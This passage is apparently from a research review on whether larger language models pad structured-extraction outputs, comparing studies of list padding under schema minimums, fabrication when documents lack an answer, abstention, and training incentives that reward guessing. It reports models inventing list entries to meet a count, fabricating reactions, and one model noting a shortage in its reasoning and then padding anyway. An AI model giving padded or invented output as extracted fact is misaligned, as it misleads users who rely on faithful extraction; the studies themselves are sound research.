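The results for the two smallest models are shaky, though. The interval for the 2B model spans zero, so the minimum may have had no effect on it. The 0.8B model's negative figure is a parsing artifact. Across all conditions, 36.6% of its outputs were unreadable, and the parser counted these as empty lists. Most were unreadable because the model wrote its answer inside a copy of the schema.

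Barali and Paudel later reread the 0.8B model's outputs with a lenient parser that also looked inside the copied schemas, and only 9.8% were still unreadable. With this parser, the model's lists were too long 52.8% of the time with no count and 51.5% with a minimum. The stricter parser had hidden this over-generation. Among the 622 pairs of outputs readable in both conditions, the minimum added 0.23 entries, with an interval from −0.36 to +0.80.

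The only solid comparison left is between the 9B and 27B models. Both almost always returned readable lists, and the larger model's lists grew twice as much, with intervals that don't overlap.

### Total padding and the response to a minimum

When the prompt gave no count, the larger Qwen models added fewer extra entries. The 2B model's lists averaged 8.97 entries too many, compared with 0.98 for the 9B model and 0.52 for the 27B model. The larger models also left out fewer true items, with omission rates of 15.1% for the 2B model, 13.5% for the 9B and 5.2% for the 27B. The 27B model was the most accurate of the four models on both measures.

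Showing a minimum removed part of that advantage. The share of the 27B model's lists that were too long rose by about 38 percentage points, to roughly the 2B model's level. But the 27B model's lists were still much closer to the right length, averaging 1.72 extra entries compared with 9.56 for the 2B model.

The two measures diverge partly because the models' lists already differed when no count was specified. Without a count, 37.2% of the 2B model's lists had more entries than the minimum would have required, compared with 5.6% of the 27B model's. A list of twelve already meets a minimum of three, so the model doesn't need to lengthen it. The change in length therefore depends on how many extra entries a model's lists had to begin with, and a model that starts with accurate lists can get worse by a larger amount.

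Size also affected how well the remedies worked. When the prompt added that fewer items were fine, the share of lists that were too long fell to 18.0% for the 9B model, below its level with no count. For the 27B model it fell only to 42.2%, well above its level with no count. An "N/A" option under an enforced minimum gave the larger models an advantage again:

| Model | Lists too long, minimum enforced | Lists too long, "N/A" also allowed |
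|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91.9% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 94.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.6% | 43.6% |

A developer who wants to avoid padding would have little reason to pick the 2B model. The choice between the 9B and 27B models is less clear, because the 9B model padded less when the schema showed a minimum but missed more than twice as many true items (11.6% against 4.8%).

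### Other families in the same study

Models of nearly the same size can respond very differently to a minimum, which added 1.68 entries to Gemma 4 31B's lists but only 0.26 to Olmo 3.1 32B's. That gap is larger than the one between the 9B and 27B Qwen models, so size can't be the main influence across families. It probably also matters how often a model's lists were already too long without a count, which was 14.4% of the time for Gemma and 42.2% for Olmo.

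Barali and Paudel also ran some models on commercial hosting services, which gives two more comparisons. The minimum added 0.83 entries for gpt-oss-20b and 0.94 for gpt-oss-120b. The larger model has about six times as many parameters, but the intervals overlap so much that the results are hard to tell apart.

In the other comparison, between two Mistral models, Ministral 3 14B added 0.28 entries and Mistral Large 3, with 675 billion parameters, added 0.98. This fits the claim, but the two models belong to separate product lines, and Ministral is another model whose lists were often too long without a count.

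### When the document has no answer

Small models can invent content when there is nothing to extract. *PhantomFill* asked models about public reactions to a post with no visible replies. Qwen3.5 0.8B invented a reaction in 98% of its prose answers, and Qwen3.5 2B and Llama 3.2 3B did so in all of theirs. All three invented one every time they filled in a form, even when the form let them report insufficient evidence.

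These results rule out the idea that small models naturally stay close to the source. They can't show whether larger models are better or worse, because a score of 100% leaves no room for a larger model to do worse. Only the Gemma 4 pair has enough room in both directions, and its results conflict:

| Answer format | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|
| Prose | 65% | 88% |
| Schema with escape values | 92% | 60% |
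| Schema without escape values | 100% | 100% |

The larger model invented content in nine more trials than the smaller one when writing prose, and in thirteen fewer when the schema allowed an alternative to inventing. Each model had 40 trials in each condition.

Fabrication doesn't consistently rise or fall with tier in the Claude models either. With no escape value, Sonnet 4.6 fabricated far more often than either Haiku 4.5, the tier below, or Opus 4.8, the tier above. *PhantomFill* concludes that parameter count doesn't predict fabrication here, but the results support only the narrower claim about tier, because Anthropic doesn't publish the counts and the three models come from different releases. Haiku's low rate also came from refusing to fill in the form. On the support tickets with no transcript, all three models scored 0% in every format.

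Roig's 172-billion-token study of question answering found similarly mixed results. At 32K tokens, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 70B were almost equally likely to invent an answer (47% and 49.5%), while GLM 4.5 invented slightly less than the smaller GLM 4.5 Air. Both gaps are small compared with the gap between the two families, consistent with Roig's finding that family matters more than size. Because the answers were short, the study measures how often models invent answers but provides little evidence about how many entries they would add to a list.

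### A small model that writes ten times too much

The most extreme figures on length come from tests on TLA+, a formal language that engineers use to describe how computer systems should behave. Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tested 30 models in *Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* In one test, 25 open-weight models received the first half of a specification, with comments and configuration, and had to write the second half. On average, they wrote 3.46 times as much text as the reference.

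| Model | Length of output relative to the reference |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.16 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.00 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.09 |

The figures of 9.84 for a 1B model and 0.09 for a 235B model are far apart, but the models come from different families. The 235B model's figure is also low because it left the task unfinished. It had half a specification to write and produced less than a tenth of that text, and Qwen3 30B wrote almost nothing. The two Llama models make a better comparison because the larger one wrote close to the right amount. Their results count against the claim that larger models add more, though the two models come from slightly different releases.

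The same study lists a total of about 1.14 million tokens for the 1.5B version of DeepSeek R1 and 12,000 for the 70B version, which suggests that some very small models keep writing long after they should stop. Qwen3.5-2B similarly writes far too many entries when the prompt doesn't request a particular number.

However, a length ratio can't separate made-up material from reasoning or repetition. QwQ, a reasoning model, wrote 7.71 times the expected amount, and all 26 of its outputs in this test included reasoning that didn't belong there. Much of what a model writes in a specification is also meant to be new, unlike in a record extracted from a document.

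Bisharat and colleagues conclude that size doesn't predict quality, citing DeepSeek R1 8B. With a prompt that described the parts of a specification in turn, 14 of the 8B model's 26 outputs passed a program that checks a system's behavior, while none of the 70B version's did. They also write that the 8B model did better with every prompting method, but in their half-completion test the 70B model produced three syntactically valid outputs and the 8B model produced one. These results measure correctness and don't directly show whether larger models over-generate more.

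### Blank fields and copied schemas

A small model can also appear faithful because it fails to extract values. *VAREX* tested models on 1,777 US government forms filled with synthetic data and found this problem in the h2oVL Mississippi family, where the 800-million-parameter version left 52% of fields empty and the 2-billion-parameter version left 27%. Both usually returned the right structure, so a validator would have found few errors.

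The blanks were more common late in the record. The 800M model was 2.1 times as accurate on the first quarter of the schema's fields as on the last, and the 2B model was 1.4 times. *VAREX* suggests that the models lacked the capacity to finish the output. The prompt may have contributed, because it gave these models a template with empty values, and they could match the required format by copying the template.

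The 800M model left half the form empty, which would give it an advantage if only unsupported values were counted. It got just 34.2% of values exactly right, compared with 61.3% for the 2B model.

Other small models copied the schema or wrapped their answers in it. Here are the scores for two families on images of the forms:

| Model | Values exactly right, all documents | Values exactly right, documents with the correct format |
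|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5 1B | 28.2% | 72.7% |
| InternVL3.5 2B | 85.6% | not reported |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 34.2% | 91.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 96.6% | not reported |

The 2B version of Qwen3-VL could already read most of the forms, so the first column overstates how much reading ability improves between 2 and 8 billion parameters. The 2B model was failing to put its answers in the required format, especially when the schema used reusable definitions. When the researchers wrote those definitions out in full, its accuracy on the affected documents rose from 27.4% to 91.8%.

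Training can have the same effect. NuExtract 2.0, the 2B extraction model, is a retrained version of Qwen2-VL 2B. It got 90.8% of values right, compared with 9.7% for the original. NuExtract used its own prompt format, which may account for some of the improvement, but the two models are the same size, so size alone doesn't explain why small models return so little.

*VAREX* reports that between 2 and 4 billion parameters, the typical failure changes from broken or empty output to misread text, missed fields and invented values. A count of invented values alone could therefore rise across that range even as the records became far more useful.

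Narasimhan (2026), in *Less Is More*, found a similar format problem in two families of text models. The models had to turn English questions about computer code into JSON with a fixed schema, and a program then converted the JSON into a search query. Each model attempted 20 tasks, three times each.

| Model | Outputs that ran successfully | Correct results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65.0% | 35.0% |
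| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.3% | 35.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 55.0% |

Narasimhan compared two sizes of model in each of two families, Qwen and Llama, under the same conditions, which is the right design for testing the claim about over-generation. Of the outputs that ran, about 54% from the smaller Qwen model and about 66% from the smaller Llama model were correct. These rates are close to those of the larger models, although the small models may have succeeded mainly on easier questions. The results cover only format and correctness, however, so they don't show which models would add entries to a list.

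### Precision and recall in two families

Reporting precision and recall separately helps to distinguish models that make few errors because they are accurate from those that make few because they output little. *EXSTRUCTINY* (Sibue, Muñoz Garza and colleagues, 2026) reports both for models reading images of forms, financial reports, slides and web pages. The benchmark has 304 queries, and 41% of them ask for something that isn't in the document. A language model matched the fields in each output to those in the gold answer.

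If R is recall and P is precision, the results also give a rough estimate of how much each model added:

```
fields returned per gold field  = R / P
unmatched fields per gold field = R / P − R
```

These are estimates because the published scores are averages over queries.

| Model | Recall | Precision | Fields returned per gold field | Unmatched fields per gold field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 65.1% | 68.5% | 0.95 | 0.30 |
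| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 72.3% | 77.1% | 0.94 | 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 73.7% | 75.2% | 0.98 | 0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 80.5% | 83.8% | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 59.6% | 62.4% | 0.96 | 0.36 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 72.6% | 70.9% | 1.02 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.8% | 72.8% | 1.05 | 0.29 |

In both families, the largest model added fewer unmatched fields than the smallest. The larger Gemma models returned more fields overall, but the increase came from fields that belonged in the answer. Someone who looked only at output length might mistake this increase for over-generation.

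The Qwen trend isn't perfectly smooth, since the 32B model added slightly more than the 7B. The measure can also miss invented values, because matching only checks whether a field corresponds to one in the gold answer, and the benchmark scores the value separately. A model that invents a date for a field that should be null could still get credit for returning the field.

Small models also often failed to follow the required format, which called for a page number and location with each extracted value. Only 37.2% of the values from Qwen2.5-VL 3B met those rules, compared with 88.8% for the 72B model. The rate was 5.1% for Kimi-VL, which has 16 billion parameters. Sibue and colleagues treat Kimi-VL as an exception to the trend with size, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token, so by that measure it belongs with the small models.

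### Comparisons of accuracy and format

Several other benchmarks compare models of different sizes, and their results are easy to mistake for evidence about over-generation. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (SOB) concludes that size doesn't predict the quality of structured output. Its examples compare different families, such as Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, scoring slightly above GPT-5. Within families, the larger model had the higher Value Accuracy on all three kinds of source:

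| Model | Text | Image | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 77.8% | 52.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.1% | 55.2% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5-Mini | 77.9% | 48.4% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 52.6% | 18.8% |

Value Accuracy is unaffected by entries added at the end of a list unless they trigger the benchmark's coverage penalty. The benchmark's two structural scores are a better guide to over-generation, because combining them gives an estimate of the share of a model's paths that belong in the gold answer. On valid outputs for the meeting transcripts, that share was roughly 82% for GPT-5 and 84% for GPT-5-Mini, but 93% for Qwen3-235B and 90% for Qwen3-30B. The larger GPT model seems to have added slightly more surplus structure than the smaller one, and the larger Qwen model slightly less. Neither difference is strong evidence, because there were only 115 transcripts and the shares were calculated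 from averages.

Tenckhoff and colleagues tested 22 open models on short emails and found that how they prompted a model mattered more than its size. Their scores combine accuracy with formatting, so a small model can rank low because it produced invalid JSON. Their emails also have no missing details for a model to make up.

In Contextual AI's *ExtractBench*, the smaller model did better at formatting in two families. Gemini 3 Flash returned 25 valid records out of 35, compared with 21 for Gemini 3 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned 15, compared with 12 for Claude Opus 4.5. The failures were broken or missing output, not extra entries.

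In two other experiments, larger models were better at reproducing data they already had. In the nesting test by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, the larger Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models could organize many more records than the smaller ones. In Hoang's test of filtering flight tables, Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle larger tables than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Hoang's test is closer to the question because it counts added rows as errors, but it also counts missing rows as errors.

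The table below groups the comparisons by what they measured. "Larger" refers to a higher product tier where the company doesn't publish the size.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome measured | Result for the larger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Added material** | | | |
| Barali and Paudel | Qwen3.5 9B and 27B | Entries added when the schema shows a minimum | More |
| Barali and Paudel | Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 27B | Extra entries with no count | Fewer |
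| Barali and Paudel | gpt-oss 20B and 120B | Entries added when the schema shows a minimum | No clear difference |
| Barali and Paudel | Ministral 3 14B and Mistral Large 3 | Entries added when the schema shows a minimum | More |
| Sibue and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL 3B to 72B, Gemma 3 4B to 27B | Unmatched fields | Fewer |
| Bisharat and colleagues | Llama 1B and 70B | Length of output | Much shorter, close to the reference |
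| **Invented answers** | | | |
| *PhantomFill* | Gemma 4 E4B and 26B | Invented reactions | More in prose, fewer with escape values |
| *PhantomFill* | Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus | Invented reactions | No order by tier |
| Roig | Llama 1B and 70B | Invented short answers | About the same |
| **Missing material** | | | |
| *VAREX* | h2oVL 800M and 2B | Empty fields | Fewer |
| **Accuracy or format** | | | |
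| *VAREX* | InternVL3.5 1B and 2B, Qwen3-VL 2B and 8B | Values exactly right | More |
| *The Structured Output Benchmark* | Qwen3 30B and 235B, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5 | Values exactly right | More |
| Narasimhan | Qwen 7B and 72B, Llama 8B and 70B | Outputs that ran successfully | More |
| Tenckhoff and colleagues | 22 open models | Accuracy and format combined | Prompting mattered more than size |
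| *ExtractBench* (Contextual AI) | Gemini 3 Flash and Pro, Claude Sonnet and Opus | Valid records | Fewer |
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues | Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, small and large | Values in the right place | More |
| Hoang | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | Correctly filtered tables | More |

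## Why a larger model might add too much

In the Qwen3.5 family, the 27B model's lists grew more than the 9B model's when the schema showed a minimum, but had fewer extra entries when the schema gave no count. The explanation can't just be that larger models write more, because the 27B model would then have had more extra entries without a count too.

At least five mechanisms could make a larger model add material. Most of the evidence for them comes from tasks other than extraction, so it may not apply to a list of Ana's requests.

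### A stated count becomes a target

A minimum list length is an instruction, and larger models are usually better at following instructions. If the schema requires three requests and Ana's email has two, a small model may list whatever it would have listed without the minimum, while a larger one may add a third request to meet it.

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, tested the same Qwen3.5 family, from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. They gave the models familiar tasks with unusual instructions, such as choosing a wrong option in a multiple-choice question, reporting the opposite of a text's sentiment, or returning twice the answer to a math problem. They then measured how often a model gave the usual answer anyway:

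```
failure rate = questions answered correctly under both instructions
               / questions answered correctly under the normal instruction
```

On reading-comprehension questions from middle-school exams, the failure rate was 95.7% for the 0.8B model and 4.2% for the 27B model. Random choice among the four options would give a failure rate of 25%, so the smallest model was still doing the usual task. Bad formatting can't explain this, because the software only compared the probabilities of the four option letters. Failure rates generally fell as model size increased on the other tasks too. The main exception was a set of arithmetic problems, where the 27B model failed to double its answer more often than the 9B model did.

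The trend is much flatter on ordinary instructions. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) used IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, such as mentioning a keyword at least three times. With reasoning off, Qwen3 4B followed every instruction in 73.0% of prompts, the 8B model in 75.1%, and the 14B model in 76.5%.

Models may also treat a number as a target when nobody asks them to reach it. *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) used 123 short passages by learners of English, each with three to seven errors, and stated an error count in the prompt. Barali and Paudel report that when the stated count rose from two below the true number to two above it, four GPT and Claude models reported over three more errors on average, while the number reported by Gemini models barely changed. This supports the idea that models treat counts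 as targets, but it doesn't show that larger models do so more, because the companies behind these models don't publish their sizes.

The problem with this explanation is that "list all the requests" is also an instruction, and a model's ability to follow instructions doesn't determine which of two conflicting instructions it will follow. The 27B model also responded less than the 9B model when told that fewer items were fine, though a model better at following instructions should have responded at least as much.

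To test whether models pad lists because they follow requested counts, one could measure how closely each model follows harmless counts, such as a request for exactly five sentences. If models that follow those counts pad their lists no more than models that ignore them, following counts is probably not the cause.

### Invention takes the place of repetition

When a model runs out of correct items, it has to stop or generate something else. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found that weaker models then mostly repeat earlier items, while stronger models invent new ones.

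The researchers' main experiment used 95 trivia questions, each with at most 15 correct answers, and prompts that asked for 25. One prompt began a list of 25 colors in the Olympic rings, which have only five colors. The researchers marked the first appearance of each answer as correct or invented, and later appearances as repeats. They relied most on the Pythia models, whose developers trained every size on the same data in the same way. The larger models gave more correct answers and more invented ones, and repeated themselves less. The OLMo and Llama 2 families showed the same trend.

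Researchers also asked models for lists about people and things that don't exist, such as 25 manga by a fictional artist. Invented answers accounted for about 15% of the output from Pythia models with under a billion parameters and over 30% from larger ones. No Pythia model declined to answer.

The trend didn't depend on asking for too many items. With the number 25 removed from the trivia prompts, repeats fell from an average of 16.4 to 9.7 as the Pythia models grew, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Total errors fell from 19.3 to 15.9, but more of them were inventions, which are harder to catch than repeats because a program can delete a repeated entry without any information about the subject.

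Barali and Paudel leave repeats out of their count of entries, which could distort a comparison of padded lists. Suppose one model fills a list of three by writing "Fix the radiator" three times, and another writes it once and invents two more repairs. Both lists have three entries, but only the second counts as too long. Some of the apparent increase with model size could come from larger models filling the same slots with new entries instead of repeats.

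But these models were recalling facts from memory, and Ivgi and colleagues leave faithfulness to a supplied text for future work. A model given a document can also copy irrelevant text from it, and most padding is text of this kind. Setting a minimum also did not push models toward invention. In Barali and Paudel's results, the invented share of the extra entries was about as high (29.8%) when the schema gave no count.

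The models are also old, and many were base models, which lack the later training that teaches models to follow instructions and end their answers. Even among these, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B was an exception, giving fewer answers of every kind because it often stopped early or changed the subject. Prompting was less effective than training here. Nearly all the instruction-tuned models invented more when told to list only facts they were sure of.

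A researcher could test this explanation on documents by counting repeated, copied and invented entries separately at each model size. The explanation fails if larger models add more copied or invented entries without a matching drop in repeated ones.

### Larger models elaborate

A third possibility is that larger models tend to say more than a question needs, and that the extra text introduces errors. The main evidence is *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026), which tested 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), small models outperformed large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The large models' answers to those problems averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for the small models.

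Hakim then asked seven models to answer the 115 problems briefly, for example in under 50 words for math:

| | Normal prompt | Brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Small models, accuracy | 84.4% | about 81% |
| Large models, accuracy | 40.2% | 66.5% |
| Gap | 44.2 points | 14.8 points |

Short answers raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 points. Hakim concludes that large models "overthink" these problems and already had the ability to solve them.

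Hakim's choice of problems inflates the gap. If you give 1,485 problems to two groups of models, one group will do better on some of them by luck, and Hakim kept only the problems on which the small models did better. Any rewording of the prompt would change some answers and shrink the part of the gap that is due to luck. The study has no control for this, such as a reworded prompt that doesn't ask for brevity. Luck probably isn't the whole explanation, because if it were, the small models should have lost more than three points. But the large models did better on 715 problems, about six times as many as the small models did, and the study doesn't test whether brevity would help or hurt on those problems.

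The choice of models also inflates the gap. Hakim picked large models that showed the effect strongly, and describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound. Two of the four "large" models in this test, with 32 and 67 billion parameters, are below the study's threshold of 70 billion. According to the text, 11 of the 31 models meet that threshold, but the list of models includes only four. The reversal in the title, where large models overtook small ones, occurred on two benchmarks that together supplied 24 problems.

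Asking for brief answers didn't narrow the gap on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages and the closest of the five benchmarks to question answering over documents. The gap went from 23.5 to 24.3 points. Hakim suggests that models need to elaborate to connect sentences in a passage. A simpler explanation is that the "brief" prompt invited longer answers than the normal one. The normal prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the "brief" prompt allowed ten words and asked for a reason.

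Even if larger models do elaborate more, writing a long explanation is different from writing a long list, and most schemas have no field for commentary. If elaboration explains the extra items, larger models should add more of them when the prompt doesn't specify a number. The 9B and 27B Qwen models did the opposite, which is evidence against this explanation. Elaboration might still affect the text inside each field. If larger models don't write longer descriptions of the same repair either, elaboration would explain little about their structured output.

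### Memory supplies a plausible value

Larger models store more facts from training, so they have more material to fill a gap with. Suppose an invoice names a well-known company but leaves out its address. A small model may not know the address, while a large one may remember it correctly and add it to the output.

Experiments on this usually give a model context that contradicts what it has memorized. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) told 31 models something false, such as that the capital of Poland is London, and then asked for the capital of Poland. They did the same with five other types of fact, including who wrote a book and who founded a company. Across all the models, the rank correlation between size and the share of answers given from memory was +0.53, where +1 would mean that a larger model always gave more answers from memory.

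Part of this trend arises because small models can't recall the fact. Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the author of any book in the test, even without a false statement in the prompt, so they had no recalled answer to compete with the false one. Their apparent faithfulness to the context on those questions is another case of a small model looking good because it lacks an ability.

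The trend also varies by model family and type of fact. The average correlation was +0.85 for the base versions of Qwen3 and +0.50 for Pythia, and in Pythia it was negative for the locations of company headquarters. The wording of the question could matter more than any difference in size. Qwen3-14B never gave the memorized capital in the standard question-and-answer format, but gave it 95% of the time when the question was an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". The result of a comparison that uses a single prompt could therefore depend heavily on which prompt is chosen.

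By contrast, *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), which compared Llama 2 7B with Llama 2 70B, suggests that a larger model can be a costly way to reduce reliance on memorized answers. Both models were still more likely to keep a wrong answer if it also appeared in the document. Real documents may affect models differently from one-sentence falsehoods because they provide more information. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens, all 31 models relied on the context more.

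Longer contexts don't necessarily help, though. *Harnessing the Unseen* (2025) found that when a document contradicts what a model has stored, the model relies more on memory as the context gets longer. Models also draw on memory when there is no conflict. In *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* (2024), Tao, Hiatt and colleagues gave nine models a text and an open-ended question about it, and about 30% of the content in the answers came from stored knowledge. Unlike an open-ended question, an extraction prompt usually doesn't allow such additions.

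This research is hard to apply to extraction because copying values takes very little stored knowledge, and *Task Matters* (2025) found that conflicts between memory and context have little effect on such tasks. For example, the date by which Ana wants her lamps isn't in any model's training data. Memory also can't explain why a model pads its output with text from the document, such as an email's sign-off. At most, it explains invented values, mainly those about well-known people, places and companies.

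A researcher could test this by removing the same fields from documents about famous companies and from matching documents about fictional ones. If larger models fill the blanks equally often in both, remembered facts aren't the source. Models already invent answers about the fictional companies in Roig's benchmark, so they can do this without remembered facts. They may draw on general knowledge of typical rents, but a small model can do that too.

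### Training rewards an answer

Models may also add material because their training favors complete answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students taking an exam that has no penalty for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn zero, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, including IFEval, gave no credit for "I don't know". Supplying documents doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still has a better expected score when the answer isn't in them.

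Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the prompt and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, then:

```
expected score = p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)
```

The expected score for answering is above zero only when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is greater than the confidence threshold t. With a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

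Lists have a similar incentive even when the score does penalize extra entries. Take a list with an F1 score of F, and add one entry that has probability p of being correct. With C correct entries so far, P entries in the output and G in the gold answer:

```
F before = 2C / (P + G)
F after  = (2C + 2p) / (P + G + 1)     (expected value)
```

Adding an entry to a list raises the expected F1 score whenever p, the probability that the entry is right, is greater than F/2, where F is the list's current F1. If a list has an F1 of 0.8, adding an entry with a 45% chance of being right still improves the expected score. A model tuned to maximize F1 should therefore include many entries that are more likely wrong than right.

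Training on human preferences may reward length. Many developers train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to score well on it. Hakim cites earlier research that found a bias toward longer answers in these reward models, and suggests that larger models learn to fit this bias more closely. This is one of the few proposals that link a training reward to model size, but Hakim doesn't test it.

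*PhantomFill* makes the related argument that developers train models to treat a schema as a hard requirement and abstaining as a mild preference, so models follow the schema when the two conflict. That would explain why results across the Claude tiers don't track model size, if Anthropic trained only some of them to handle this conflict. *PhantomFill* infers this from the models' behavior, without access to how Anthropic trained them.

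The best evidence on training comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). It tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, such as how much medicine to give a dog whose weight isn't given, and measured how often they declined to give a definite answer. A language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally often on average. Training for reasoning had a much larger effect than size. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, at 32 and 70 billion parameters, with the ordinary models they were built from, and the reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models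 can internally recognize that a problem has no solution without reporting it, much as Qwen3.5-9B noted the shortage of items before padding its lists.

Kirichenko and colleagues also followed Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 whose developers released a copy after each stage of training:

1. Training on example answers improved abstention on most types of question. It sharply reduced it on questions that lack necessary context, which are the ones most like a field that the document can't fill.
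2. Training on human preferences generally improved abstention further.
3. Reinforcement learning on math problems and checkable instructions reduced it.

The third stage fits the idea that rewarding correct answers teaches models to guess. It also connects this explanation to the first one, since a required count is a typical checkable instruction. The second stage is some evidence against the claim that preference training makes models add too much, although abstaining from a question and keeping a list short are different behaviors.

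This explanation's weak point is that it applies to models of every size. A reward for guessing could make all of them add material without making the larger ones add more, as the flat results for Llama 3.1 suggest. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with ordinary grading and one that loses points for unsupported entries and gains them for correct blanks. If both copies pad their lists equally, the reward isn't the cause.

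### Separating size from training

Training can change these behaviors even when model size stays the same. Fouilhé and colleagues report that instruction tuning raised the share of memorized answers by 20.9 percentage points over the base models in the Ministral 3 family, while the equivalent training lowered it by 12.7 points in Qwen3. Ivgi and colleagues found that a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model shifted from repetition to invention as its pre-training went on. A difference between a small and a large model could therefore come from training even when the two share a family name. Farajidizaji and Raina describe the Qwen3.5 models as sharing a training recipe, which makes the family a good choice for comparing sizes, but the same recipe can still affect small and large models differently.

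An experiment could separate the effect of model size from the effect of rewards by varying both. Researchers would start with base models of at least three sizes, all trained on the same data, and make two versions of each, using the same examples and the same amount of training. One version would get ordinary rewards. The other would get credit for short lists and blank fields where those are correct, and none for length.

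Every model would then process the same documents, which should contain fewer items than the schema's minimum. To stop a model from looking good because its lists were already too long, the researchers could use only documents that all the models get exactly right when the prompt gives no count. As in Hakim's study, some of those perfect lists will be lucky, so the comparison needs a control prompt that changes the schema without asking for more items, such as one that sets a maximum.

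The main outcome would be the number of extra entries under a minimum, less the number under the control prompt. Repeats would need a separate count. With size measured relative to the smallest model, and "training" equal to 0 for the standard version and 1 for the other, the analysis would fit:

```
extra entries = a + b × log(size) + c × training + d × log(size) × training
```

Here b is the effect of size under standard training, c is the effect of the new rewards on the smallest model, and d is how much those rewards change the effect of size. If size matters regardless of the rewards, b will be positive and d close to zero. If larger models add more only because they learn the standard rewards more thoroughly, b will be positive and d will be about −b, so the trend disappears in the retrained models. If b is close to zero, size has little or no effect under standard training, and differences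 between commercial models probably come from how their developers trained them.

Training six or more models this way would be expensive, but a smaller version of the experiment needs no training. The Tülu 3 checkpoints exist at both 8 and 70 billion parameters, so anyone with enough computing power could run them on Barali and Paudel's documents and see at which training stage, if any, the larger model starts to add more than the smaller one. Each stage changes several things at once, so the result would narrow down the cause but not identify the particular reward responsible.
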